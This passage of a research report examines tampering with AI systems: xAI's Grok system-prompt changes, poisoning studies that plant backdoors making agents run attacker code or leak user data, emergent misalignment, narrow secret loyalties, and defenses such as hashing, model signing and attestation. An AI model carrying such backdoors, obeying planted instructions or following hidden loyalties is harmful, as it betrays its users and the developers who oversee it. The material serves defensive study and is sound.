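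This comes close to a controlled experiment, because the reporters changed the prompt while keeping the questions the same. The prompts clearly affected Grok's answers, though not always in the direction xAI seemed to want. The prompt changes were also xAI's own, so they were not compromises if integrity is defined by authorization, even though some altered Grok's politics more broadly than the February instruction did.

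### What xAI's remedies could show

After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The July events tested these measures within two months.

Publishing the prompts made xAI's deliberate changes much easier to follow. Journalists noticed the July 4 change because it appeared on GitHub, and a public record of old prompts makes a test like the Times' practical. Few other developers published theirs. As of July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), and Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose the prompts for their own hosted services.

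However, a published prompt is evidence about Grok's behavior only if xAI is using it. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that one line the company blamed for the July incident was missing from the history of its published prompts. Someone who checked GitHub on July 8 would have read different instructions from the ones Grok was following. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison argued that the copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

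Automatic updates to the public copy of the prompt would fix honest mistakes, but they would help less against an intruder who changes the prompt after the system has made that copy. The text also reached Grok through a code update in July, so the record would have to include everything the serving stack adds to the conversation, not just one file. The Future of Life Institute mentions another developer whose published prompt left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

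Asking the chatbot for its prompt is a different check, and it exposed the February change. The model can answer from text it has just read, but the operator can instruct it not to reveal that text, and the answer may be incomplete or made up. With Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, Willison could not tell whether the company was hiding the prompt, the display was failing, or the model was repeating a different prompt it had found online.

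A third possibility is to compare the service's answers with answers produced under the published prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tried its method for detecting ideological changes on Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest the method also works on long, real-world prompts, although the researchers tested only that one alteration.

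xAI's review process had already failed twice when the company promised more review. According to eWeek, code reviewers missed the February change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the May change got around the existing process. A review rule that the system does not enforce can remind forgetful employees, but it does not stop someone determined to bypass it. Even an enforced review of the prompt file might not have stopped the July update, because the change was in the code that assembled the instructions.

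Monitoring found the July problem, but slowly. The faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. xAI says it noticed the bad answers the next morning, but it didn't disable the chatbot until that afternoon. Grok's posts were unusually easy to notice because they were public and outrageous. Monitoring might never catch a prompt that slightly changed financial advice, or changed it only for certain customers.

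None of these measures covers the other ways a company can alter a chatbot. In April 2025, tests found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the outputs. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such controls too.

### Is this an alignment failure?

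An AI system is usually called aligned if it acts on the goals and values its developer intended. In the February incident, Grok did not act on them, even though its weights, and so whatever values its training had produced, had not changed. Restoring the old text seems to have restored the old behavior. Nolan's article, published the day after Babuschkin's explanation, quotes Grok as saying once again that Musk amplifies disinformation. Similarly, a week after the May incident, Grok drew on mainstream academic sources to answer questions about South Africa and the Holocaust.

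This is a good reason to call such cases failures of control over the model's instructions. Retraining Grok would have been the wrong repair, since the next person to edit the prompt could have caused the same problem. In the template experiments, Fogel and colleagues gave similar false instructions to 18 models from seven families, and accuracy collapsed in nearly all of them. A weakness this common comes from training models to obey the operator's part of the conversation, and can hardly be the result of one developer's poor choice of values.

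The weights are still partly responsible, because they determine how far a model will go in following an instruction. In February, Grok roughly followed the added line. In July, it praised Hitler, although the lines xAI blamed were only instructions to use a blunt and engaging style that matched the conversation. A model with more robust values would have refused to match the tone of a hateful post. xAI partly conceded this when it said that the instructions steered Grok into ignoring its core values.

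Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a post in which Musk describes spending hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but blames bad material in the underlying model. If Musk was right, no wording of the prompt would have been enough. His remark is weak evidence about the model, though, because he is an owner with strong views about what Grok should say.

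Developers could train models to refuse harmful instructions even from the operator. This would help against a template altered to make an agent steal card details, which no honest operator would want, but it would do little against an instruction to recommend one supplier or avoid one topic. Legitimate operators often give such instructions, and the model can't tell who wrote them.

Restoring the text does not always undo the effects of a change. Grok 4, which replaced the earlier model on July 9, has no surname, so it searched the web when a user asked for one. It found widely shared jokes about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" the previous day and gave that as its name. xAI changed the prompt again to stop Grok from relying on outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025). The faulty instructions were gone by then, but the posts they had produced were still online, where a search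 tool could find them and future models could train on them.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that users may mistake the effects of a system prompt for properties of the model itself. Users could also mistake a change in the weights for a change in the prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found large differences in how often they took a position on abortion and in what they said. The study could not determine from outside whether xAI intended these differences or whether they were a side effect of training. If the cause is in the weights, restoring an old prompt will not bring back the old answers.

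## When does a compromise change a model's values and not just one action?

An altered prompt affects a model only while the text stays in place. Altered training changes the weights, and the model may then behave differently in situations its training data didn't cover. Researchers have used poisoned data to make a model take a single specific action, and have also found that narrow training can shift a model's opinions or make it harmful in general. A general shift is closer to what people mean by a change of values, because it changes behavior the attacker didn't specify.

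### What access to training adds

An intruder who edits a finished model has to work out what each change to the weights will do, which is why the Lazarus edit planted only a few fixed words. An intruder in the training pipeline only has to supply examples, and the training program finds the weights to change. For each example $z$, it moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that makes $z$ more probable:

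$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z),$$

where $L(z)$ is the loss on $z$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The same step changes the loss on any other text $x$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(z).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning $z$ also makes $x$ more probable, even if nobody thought of $x$. The product is close to zero when the gradients are unrelated, so the probability of $x$ barely changes. A poisoned example can therefore teach the model one action or a general tendency, and neither the attacker nor the developer can easily predict which.

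Reward signals offer another way in. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times and a program scores each attempt. One common method gives attempt $g$ the weight

$$A_g = r_g - \bar r,$$

where $r_g$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the average score of the group. Training then makes attempts with a positive $A_g$ more likely. Someone who can alter the scores can strengthen a behavior without writing a single example of it, provided the model already shows that behavior now and then. Rando and Tramèr attacked a related stage by poisoning the human judgments from which developers build a scoring model, according to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

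Altering a checkpoint saved partway through training can have wider effects than altering a finished model, because every later training stage starts from that checkpoint, and so does every model that other people derive from the result.

### How much poison does a single behavior need?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents the attack worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up

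$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the training tokens. The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not dilute the effect.

This study tested only very simple behaviors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't support Banerjee and Aarne's conclusion that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the result does not show that 250 documents could install a complex policy in a frontier model.

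Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The planted behavior was to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. One trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally on a particular company's computers. With this trigger, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion.

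Counting 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on any one occasion. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

This reaches 92.7% when $p$ is only about 8%. Attackers may not mind, since a deployed agent meets the same circumstances again and again.

Hu and colleagues also tested a rare string as a trigger, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. It worked on only 10.5% of prompts. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a harmful action needs far more poison than gibberish does.

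Poisoning the later fine-tuning data takes fewer examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a customer-service agent on about 4,000 records of completed tasks. With 40 poisoned records the backdoor failed, and with 80 it worked about 1% of the time. With 100, the agent leaked the user's information in 97% of tasks. The poisoned agents did their normal work about as well as clean ones. Four safety models screened a similar dataset for a web-browsing agent, and none caught more than 7.5% of the poisoned examples. The model that caught the most also flagged a larger share of clean examples than of poisoned ones.

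The same study shows that an attacker may not need access to the dataset. Developers often collect training data by recording a strong "teacher" agent as it works on websites. Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in that environment, the teacher obeyed some of them, and a smaller model learned the habit by training on the recordings. After this training, the rate at which the smaller model followed the same planted instructions rose from 17% to 100% in customer-service tasks and from 41% to about 92% in web tasks.

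Microsoft studied the case of an attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that paper, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured such attacks on two Alibaba models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The planted actions deleted files, leaked information or opened the machine to an outsider.

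That attack needed a high proportion of poisoned examples. With up to one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the backdoor never worked in software projects outside the training data. With one for every four, it worked in 33% to 63% of trials on average, and with one for every two, in 84% to 95%. An attacker could hardly reach such proportions by planting text on the web, but could choose them freely if they ran the fine-tuning.

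The poisoned examples also contained reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. When Syros and colleagues left out this reasoning, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. An operator who can read the agent's reasoning may therefore see the agent acknowledge the trigger.

### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues made this question prominent with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and vulnerable code when it stated the next. The backdoor persisted through safety training, and larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train the model to stop, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it, as Lamerton and Roger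 (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

Later studies tested other kinds of clean training on agents:

| Backdoored agent | Clean training that followed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, natural trigger | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | The same | 13.1% | 10.5% |
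| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 83.8% |

(The figures from Hu and colleagues again allow 32 attempts per prompt.) Boisvert and colleagues tested clean training under especially favorable conditions. They retrained a poisoned web agent on the same dataset that had carried the poison, with every malicious record removed, and the backdoor still worked every time.

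The formula for reinforcement learning suggests why a backdoor can survive training on clean tasks. If the trigger never appears in those tasks, none of the model's attempts contains the planted action, so training never penalizes it. Ordinary fine-tuning has a similar limit, since it can weaken the backdoor only to the extent that updates from the clean examples happen to affect it too.

Later training can weaken a planted behavior, but how much depends on how the behavior was planted. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's language, and further clean training slowly weakened it, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Hu and colleagues found an even larger difference between two kinds of poison. The attack succeeded 3.2% of the time in the finished agent when the poison was sample conversations showing the planted behavior, and 92.7% of the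 time when it was ordinary documents stating the planted connection as a fact. They suggest that later training overwrites the response learned from the conversations but never corrects the belief learned from the documents.

If that explanation is right, some backdoors rely on something more general than a fixed response to a trigger. But durability alone is poor evidence that a model's values have changed, since a model can keep a behavior simply because its later training never elicits it.

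### From a narrow lesson to a general change

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change the views it expresses on unrelated subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with answers that leaned right or left. The model then expressed right-wing or left-wing views on subjects far from economics. Questions about music had a similar effect, as did data resembling what a business might use, such as answers from a human resources department.

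This takes few resources and can give a model a consistent political tilt, but evaluators can find such a tilt more easily than any other form of subversion.

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of harmful generalization. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also began to give toxic and harmful responses to general prompts. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

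In the controls, training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code did not produce it either when the data gave an educational reason for wanting the code, even though the model still learned to write flawed code. The models seem to have learned something about the intentions behind the code and applied it to other subjects.

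How often the harm appears depends heavily on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, led to broad misalignment at a rate of 4.75%, compared with about 24% for full fine-tuning. Even at the higher rate, the model behaves acceptably most of the time. The paper also cites Rao and colleagues, who ran models through repeated cycles of harmful training and repair. They argue that the evidence for emergent misalignment, and for ways of reversing it, is less robust than earlier papers reported.

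Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that the training data need not be harmful. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds could take on a broader 19th-century persona, and its answers changed on questions unrelated to birds.

This line of work led to inductive backdoors, which Lamerton and Roger describe as arising from generalization over training examples that are each benign. In an ordinary poisoned dataset, the trigger and the bad behavior occur together, so a filter can search for examples that contain both. With an inductive backdoor, the model infers the connection from a pattern across many examples, so reviewing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

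Neither effect gives an attacker much control. A saboteur who trained a model to write flawed code everywhere might also make it hostile in conversation, which could expose the sabotage.

### Why would a narrow lesson spread?

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning on harmful examples shifts the persona a model adopts. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning trains it to assign the harmful examples a higher probability, and one easy way to do that is to act more like a character who would write them. That character also has views on other subjects, so the model's behavior on those subjects changes too.

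In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for these characters inside four open models. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into many directions, or features, that researchers can often match to a concept. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and models that have dropped their safeguards, and weakened features related to safety and being an assistant.

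They then tested whether the features cause the behavior. If $h$ is the model's internal state and $v$ is the direction of one feature, they could replace $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v$$

while the model was answering, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. Pushes on the misaligned models brought them back nearly to their original rates. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

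Drake and Eberstadt's experiments support the persona account, but they also show that suppressing the persona during training does not always protect a model. Removing a persona direction throughout low-rank fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model still learned its narrow coding skill. In full fine-tuning, however, steering the model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Drake and Eberstadt think training overcompensated for the steering.

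*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives a rival account, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart rather than simply moving the assistant toward a villain. The paper proposes an experiment that could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would apply harmful training while forcing the model to keep answering questionnaires correctly in the voices of many characters. If the assistant still turned harmful, it could have changed character without this collapse. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a third explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training.

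A developer would repair the model differently depending on which of these explanations is correct. Pushing the model in the opposite direction might restore an assistant that has drifted toward an existing character, but if the model has lost the distinctions between characters, there may be no intact assistant to restore.

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* raises a problem for all of this research. Models often learn to show a trait only in conditions that resemble their training, but researchers usually test them in different conditions. A low score may then mean that the trait is weak, or that it is strong but depends on a cue missing from the test. A harmful disposition can therefore be both general and conditional, which makes the distinction between a backdoor and a change of values less clear.

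### Why most backdoors are not new values

Several experiments measured how much a backdoored model changes when the trigger is absent.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada of the security company AISLE reports training the same backdoor into five open models from four companies. Training one model cost about $30. Each model added a harmless marker to every fix it made in one well-known software project. None added the marker to any of 328 other code fixes, some of them in very similar projects, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9% (at 95% confidence).

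Hu and colleagues found the planted command in at most 0.06% of answers when the trigger was absent. Syros and colleagues found no false activations in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, planted action and poison level. The remaining combination had an average false activation rate of 5%, and all of its false activations came from one project.

These tests checked for the planted action, so they could have missed other changes. An agent that had become slightly more deceptive in conversation would still have passed Mada's coding test. Lamerton and Roger came closer to measuring general change by comparing whole distributions of answers. On ordinary conversations, their altered models differed from the originals by less than 0.006 nats per token, which is very small. But an average over everyday chat is weak evidence about behavior in rare, important situations.

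The altered models' behavior also stayed narrow partly because their makers trained them that way. Mada, Syros and colleagues, and Lamerton and Roger all included training examples in which the trigger was missing and the model behaved well. When Lamerton and Roger left such examples out, their model's behavior spread to situations they had not intended. A developer who finds a backdoor therefore can't assume that the rest of the model is sound or that it is hostile, and has to test it separately.

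### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty affects a model's behavior as broadly as emergent misalignment does, and it serves a chosen person or group as reliably as a backdoor does. Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the most serious threat, but they thought the models they knew lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it.

Part of that reservation has weakened, because the agents behind the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion pursued a goal for days and with some skill. But that goal came from the test they had been given, so the episode provides no evidence that anyone can train a lasting allegiance into a model.

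Lamerton and Roger ran the first experiments on a limited form of secret loyalty, which they call a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three Alibaba models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favor one politician. If a user already held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved as normal assistants.

In conversations that met the condition, the behavior appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold such views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. The 70% figure may be somewhat too high, because when Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of the automated verdicts by hand, all five errors were false alarms.

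In the version trained without counterexamples, the loyalty extended to other politicians, mainly ones who resembled the intended beneficiary, as if the model had learned to favor a political type. An attacker who wants to help one person might therefore end up with a model that also helps that person's rivals.

This is partial evidence that secret loyalties are feasible. It shows that a model can learn to favor someone in conversations its trainers never wrote, which goes beyond repeating a fixed command. But the loyalty appeared only under a particular condition, whereas a full secret loyalty would not need one. The models also only wrote encouraging words, and none of them planned over many steps or chose its own way of helping the politician.

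The training results give some support to skepticism about secret loyalties. Under matched conditions, a fixed-trigger backdoor became nearly 100% reliable after fewer than 1,000 examples, while a secret loyalty took much longer to install and never became as reliable. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behavior. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an action that adapts to its surroundings would last as well as a fixed one. If the amount of data needed keeps growing with complexity, a full secret loyalty might require so much poisoned data that someone would notice.

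That reasoning may not hold for larger models. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted grew much stronger as models got larger, although the loyalty did not. Poisoning can also work when most of the dataset is clean. Even when Lamerton and Roger diluted their poisoned data to about 3% of the examples, the behavior still appeared in more than half of the relevant conversations. They kept the total number of poisoned examples seen in training at around 48,000, so this does not show that a small number would be enough. An AI monitor that read samples of the data could still pick out poisoned conversations at that concentration, though less precisely.

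### The step that nobody has documented

All these experiments begin after the attacker has placed the poison or taken control of the training. In a real attack that is only one link in a chain. Let $W$ mean that an intruder manages to write to a developer's training data, $K$ that the model learns the behavior and keeps it through later training, and $R$ that the company releases the model without noticing. The chance of all three is

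$$P(W)\times P(K\mid W)\times P(R\mid W,K).$$

The laboratory studies set the first term to 1 and measure the middle term, mostly in small models. A few also test parts of the last term.

An attacker can poison public training data without breaking into the developer's systems. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. Hu and colleagues needed to poison only 0.1% of the training data. Almost anyone can use this route, but an outsider can't control what the developer filters out or how it trains the model afterward. The reports that text by Pliny the Liberator affected production models concern this route, and they describe weakened safeguards, not a new allegiance.

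An intruder inside the company could choose how much poisoned data to add and at which stage of training, and could perhaps also set the scores used in reinforcement learning. Banerjee and Aarne describe such an attack from start to finish in a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which spies steal engineers' credentials and get poisoned code into the training data for a coding agent. As of early December 2026, no publicly documented intrusion at a major AI developer appears to have produced a misaligned model.

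The closest case is probably the container image that OpenAI's own agent planted in a store also used for training, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Recent package compromises have continued to target secrets. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, two malicious releases of Microsoft's software for building agents stole tokens for cloud accounts and automated build systems. Such tokens might help an attacker reach a training pipeline, but the attacker would still have to find the data, alter it and wait for a new model to be trained on it.

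The lack of a known case is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for stolen passwords, which tend to be noticed when someone uses them. A well-made backdoor could stay inactive for years, and a company that found one might not announce it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists this as an open problem: what is the most worrying attack that could still get past the best current defenses, and how does the answer change as models become more capable?

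## What can hashes, signatures and hardware attestation detect?

Most of the tampering described so far leaves a changed file, and a computer can compare two files exactly. Hashes, signatures and attestations all compare something with a reference, but they differ in what they measure, where the reference comes from and when the comparison happens. None of them examines what a model has learned, so they can confirm that a file is the expected one but not that it is safe.

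### Hashes and pinned versions

A hashing program runs every byte of a file through a fixed calculation. With SHA-256, a common choice, the result is a 256-bit number. A changed file would match the original's hash by accident with a probability of about

$$2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77},$$

and no publicly known method lets an attacker build a matching file on purpose.

The check is only as reliable as the hash it compares against. If a user copies the hash from the same page as the download, an intruder who controls the page can replace both. Careful operators pin a version by recording the hash of a copy they have chosen and refusing anything else. Someone who pinned the Mir2k models on November 25 would have rejected the altered templates that arrived a day later. Pinning a version label is weaker, because whoever controls a project can attach the label to different code, as TeamPCP did with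 Trivy's add-on.

*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a pinned hash reveals later changes to a file but can't show that the file was right when it was pinned. An operator who first downloaded the Mir2k models on November 27 would have pinned the malicious version. A check at download also can't detect changes made to the file on disk later. *Sentry* (2025) argues for verifying models and datasets at every step from data collection to deployment.

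### Signing a whole model

A digital signature ties the reference to an identity. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it puts one signature on a whole collection of files, such as weights, configuration and tokenizer. The signing program first writes a manifest

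$$m = \big\{(p_1, H(f_1)),\ \dots,\ (p_n, H(f_n))\big\},$$

where $p_i$ is a file's name, $f_i$ its contents and $H$ the hash. It then signs $m$ with a private key. A user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the local files and compares the results with the manifest.

Signers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a public signing service. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's account and records each signing in a public log. Signers then have no long-term key to protect, but anyone who takes over the account can sign. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let anyone with one stolen login token gain permanent signing access.

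The user also has to know whose signature to expect, since an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under another name. IBM's *Signature verification* guide for its Granite models tells users to check for a specific IBM address and to check that nobody has added, removed or modified files.

Suppose a company downloads a directory with four files: the weights, the tokenizer, the chat template and a configuration file. The table compares a hash of the weights alone with a signature on all four files, both checked just before the engine loads the model.

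| Change | Hash of the weights only | Signature on all four files |
|---|---|---|
| A few neurons edited in the weights file | Caught | Caught |
| Template rewritten to add an instruction | Missed | Caught |
| Tokenizer altered so that text becomes the wrong tokens | Missed | Caught |
| Configuration edited to run code during loading | Missed | Caught |
| A fifth file added | Missed | Caught, if the checking program rejects unlisted files |
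| Weights edited in memory after loading | Missed | Missed |
| Weights altered before the developer signed them | Missed | Missed |

With a GGUF file, one hash covers the weights, tokenizer and template together.

Neither check detects a change in memory, because both finish before it happens. The signature shows that the weights file on disk is the approved one, and the operator then assumes that the weights in memory still match it. Flipped bits or malicious code inside the engine can make that assumption false. Repeating the file check every hour would not help, because the file on disk would still be correct.

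### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature cannot detect tampering that happened before the file was signed. Google (2025) says that signing and checking at every step lets users trust a model, provided that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Developers can shorten the unprotected period by signing early. In the OpenSSF case study, Maruseac advises signing a model during training and verifying it at every use. NVIDIA instead signs models just before publishing them, so an intruder who altered a finished checkpoint before then would get NVIDIA's signature on the altered version.

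Signing earlier does not help against poisoned training data, because the training program itself puts the backdoor into the weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that such an attack leaves no obvious trace in the finished system, whereas a security tool can flag a modification to ordinary code. Signing has the same limit for software. In the October LiteLLM release, the company's own pipeline signed the malicious images.

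### Copies with no original to match

Signing also assumes that people run the files the developer signed. The developer's signature can't cover a volunteer's quantized copy. The volunteer could sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest volunteer's signature on a backdoored copy would be just as valid.

A better test is to repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Adapting Liu and Tsai's notation, the copy is

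$$Q = \mathcal{T}(W, r, C, M;\ E).$$

Here $W$ is the full-precision model, $r$ the recipe that sets how precisely each part is stored, $C$ the calibration measurements taken by running the model on sample text, and $M$ the tokenizer, template and other metadata. $E$ is the software and machine that did the conversion. A tester needs all five to be sure of reproducing $Q$.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a suitable file. None of these recorded $E$, which the GGUF format has no place to store, so a tester could not verify any of the files from the repository's own records. Full-precision weights and any calibration measurements were available for 148 of the 198, but the weights for a fine-tuned copy might be those of its parent model. By comparison, independent rebuilders can reproduce over 96% of the packages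 in Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

The missing details are small. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. After they supplied the exact recipe and one compiler setting, they reproduced seven bit for bit on an ordinary desktop-type processor.

The compiler setting decides how a processor computes $a \times b + c$. Some builds round once, after the addition, and others round after each operation. The difference is tiny, but it occasionally changes the scale that the program picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Forcing every build to round the same way produced identical files on both types of processor in the main comparison, with no measurable loss of quality.

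A tester might accept small differences instead of requiring an exact match. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could then be mistaken for differences that occur without tampering, and that their statistics did not detect a targeted edit at all.

Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the conversion. If the original weights contain a backdoor that quantization activates, like those Egashira and colleagues built, a correct conversion produces a harmful copy, and repeating the conversion produces the same copy. Fine-tuned copies are harder to verify because the tester would need to obtain the training data and repeat the training.

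### Lists of model components

A bill of materials lists the components that went into a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe a model's origins. Sharif, in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that they do this without cryptographic verification. A dishonest publisher can therefore write a false list.

These lists are most useful after someone has discovered a problem. If a base model turns out to have a backdoor, an operator with good records can find every system built on it. But few publishers supply the necessary information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. (Models trained from scratch have no base model to name.)

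### Provenance attestations and the Miasma packages

A provenance attestation is a signed record that is more specific than a component list. The usual framework for software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), SLSA build records identify the source repository, the exact version of the source and the automated workflow that made the package. PyPI's own attestations record only which approved publisher uploaded the file.

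In the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, the first malicious releases came out of the project's real release workflow and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded the later ones with a stolen token, and those had no attestations. Investigators used this difference to tell the two batches apart, but a user who required an attestation would have rejected only the second batch.

A larger case followed on June 1, 2026, when attackers published malicious versions of JavaScript packages that Red Hat maintains. The malware, called Miasma, stole credentials. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) counts 32 packages and traces the attack to an infected code editor extension that had compromised a GitHub account. The attackers used the account on May 29 to inject malicious code. The SANS Internet Storm Center puts the packages' combined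 downloads at about 80,000 a week. Red Hat found none of the malicious versions in its products. The packages were interface components for a web console, not AI software, but AI projects rely on the same kinds of attestations.

The malicious packages carried valid SLSA provenance. Red Hat's project used trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts releases from a project's automated workflow without a long-lived password. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that npm, the main registry for JavaScript, checked which repository and workflow a release came from, but not which branch (a parallel line of development). The attackers released their packages from temporary branches, so the review rules that protected the main branch did not apply.

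The attestations recorded all this accurately. One of them names a branch that existed for about a second. A user's program could have rejected the packages by applying the rule

$$\text{accept only if}\quad \text{signature valid}\ \wedge\ \text{repository} = R\ \wedge\ \text{branch} \in B,$$

where $R$ is the expected repository and $B$ the set of branches that the project uses for releases. Typical checks stop after the first two conditions. BoostSecurity published its analysis while the attack was still under way and inferred Red Hat's settings from what the attackers managed to do. Red Hat's final account does not discuss the attestations.

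Checking the branch would force an attacker to get malicious code into the project's official releases, which is slower and easier for colleagues to notice. It would not stop an attacker who controlled the owner's account, as the October LiteLLM intruder did. It also would not cover code that reaches developers outside a package. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that within days Miasma was also spreading through project folders that ran malicious code as soon as a developer opened them in an editor or AI coding tool.

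### Remote attestation of the serving machine

The customer of an online service has no files to hash. Remote attestation offers evidence about what a distant machine has loaded, using a trusted execution environment, a region of a computer that even its own operating system cannot read or modify. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the process. As the machine loads a program into this region, the hardware hashes the program, and the result is called the measurement. The customer sends a random number $n$, and the machine returns a report

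$$R_{\text{report}} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{program}),\ n,\ K\big).$$

The signature traces back to the chip's maker. The report includes $n$, so nobody can answer with an old report. It also includes $K$, the key for the current connection, which ties the report to the machine the customer is talking to. The customer then compares the measurement with the expected value.

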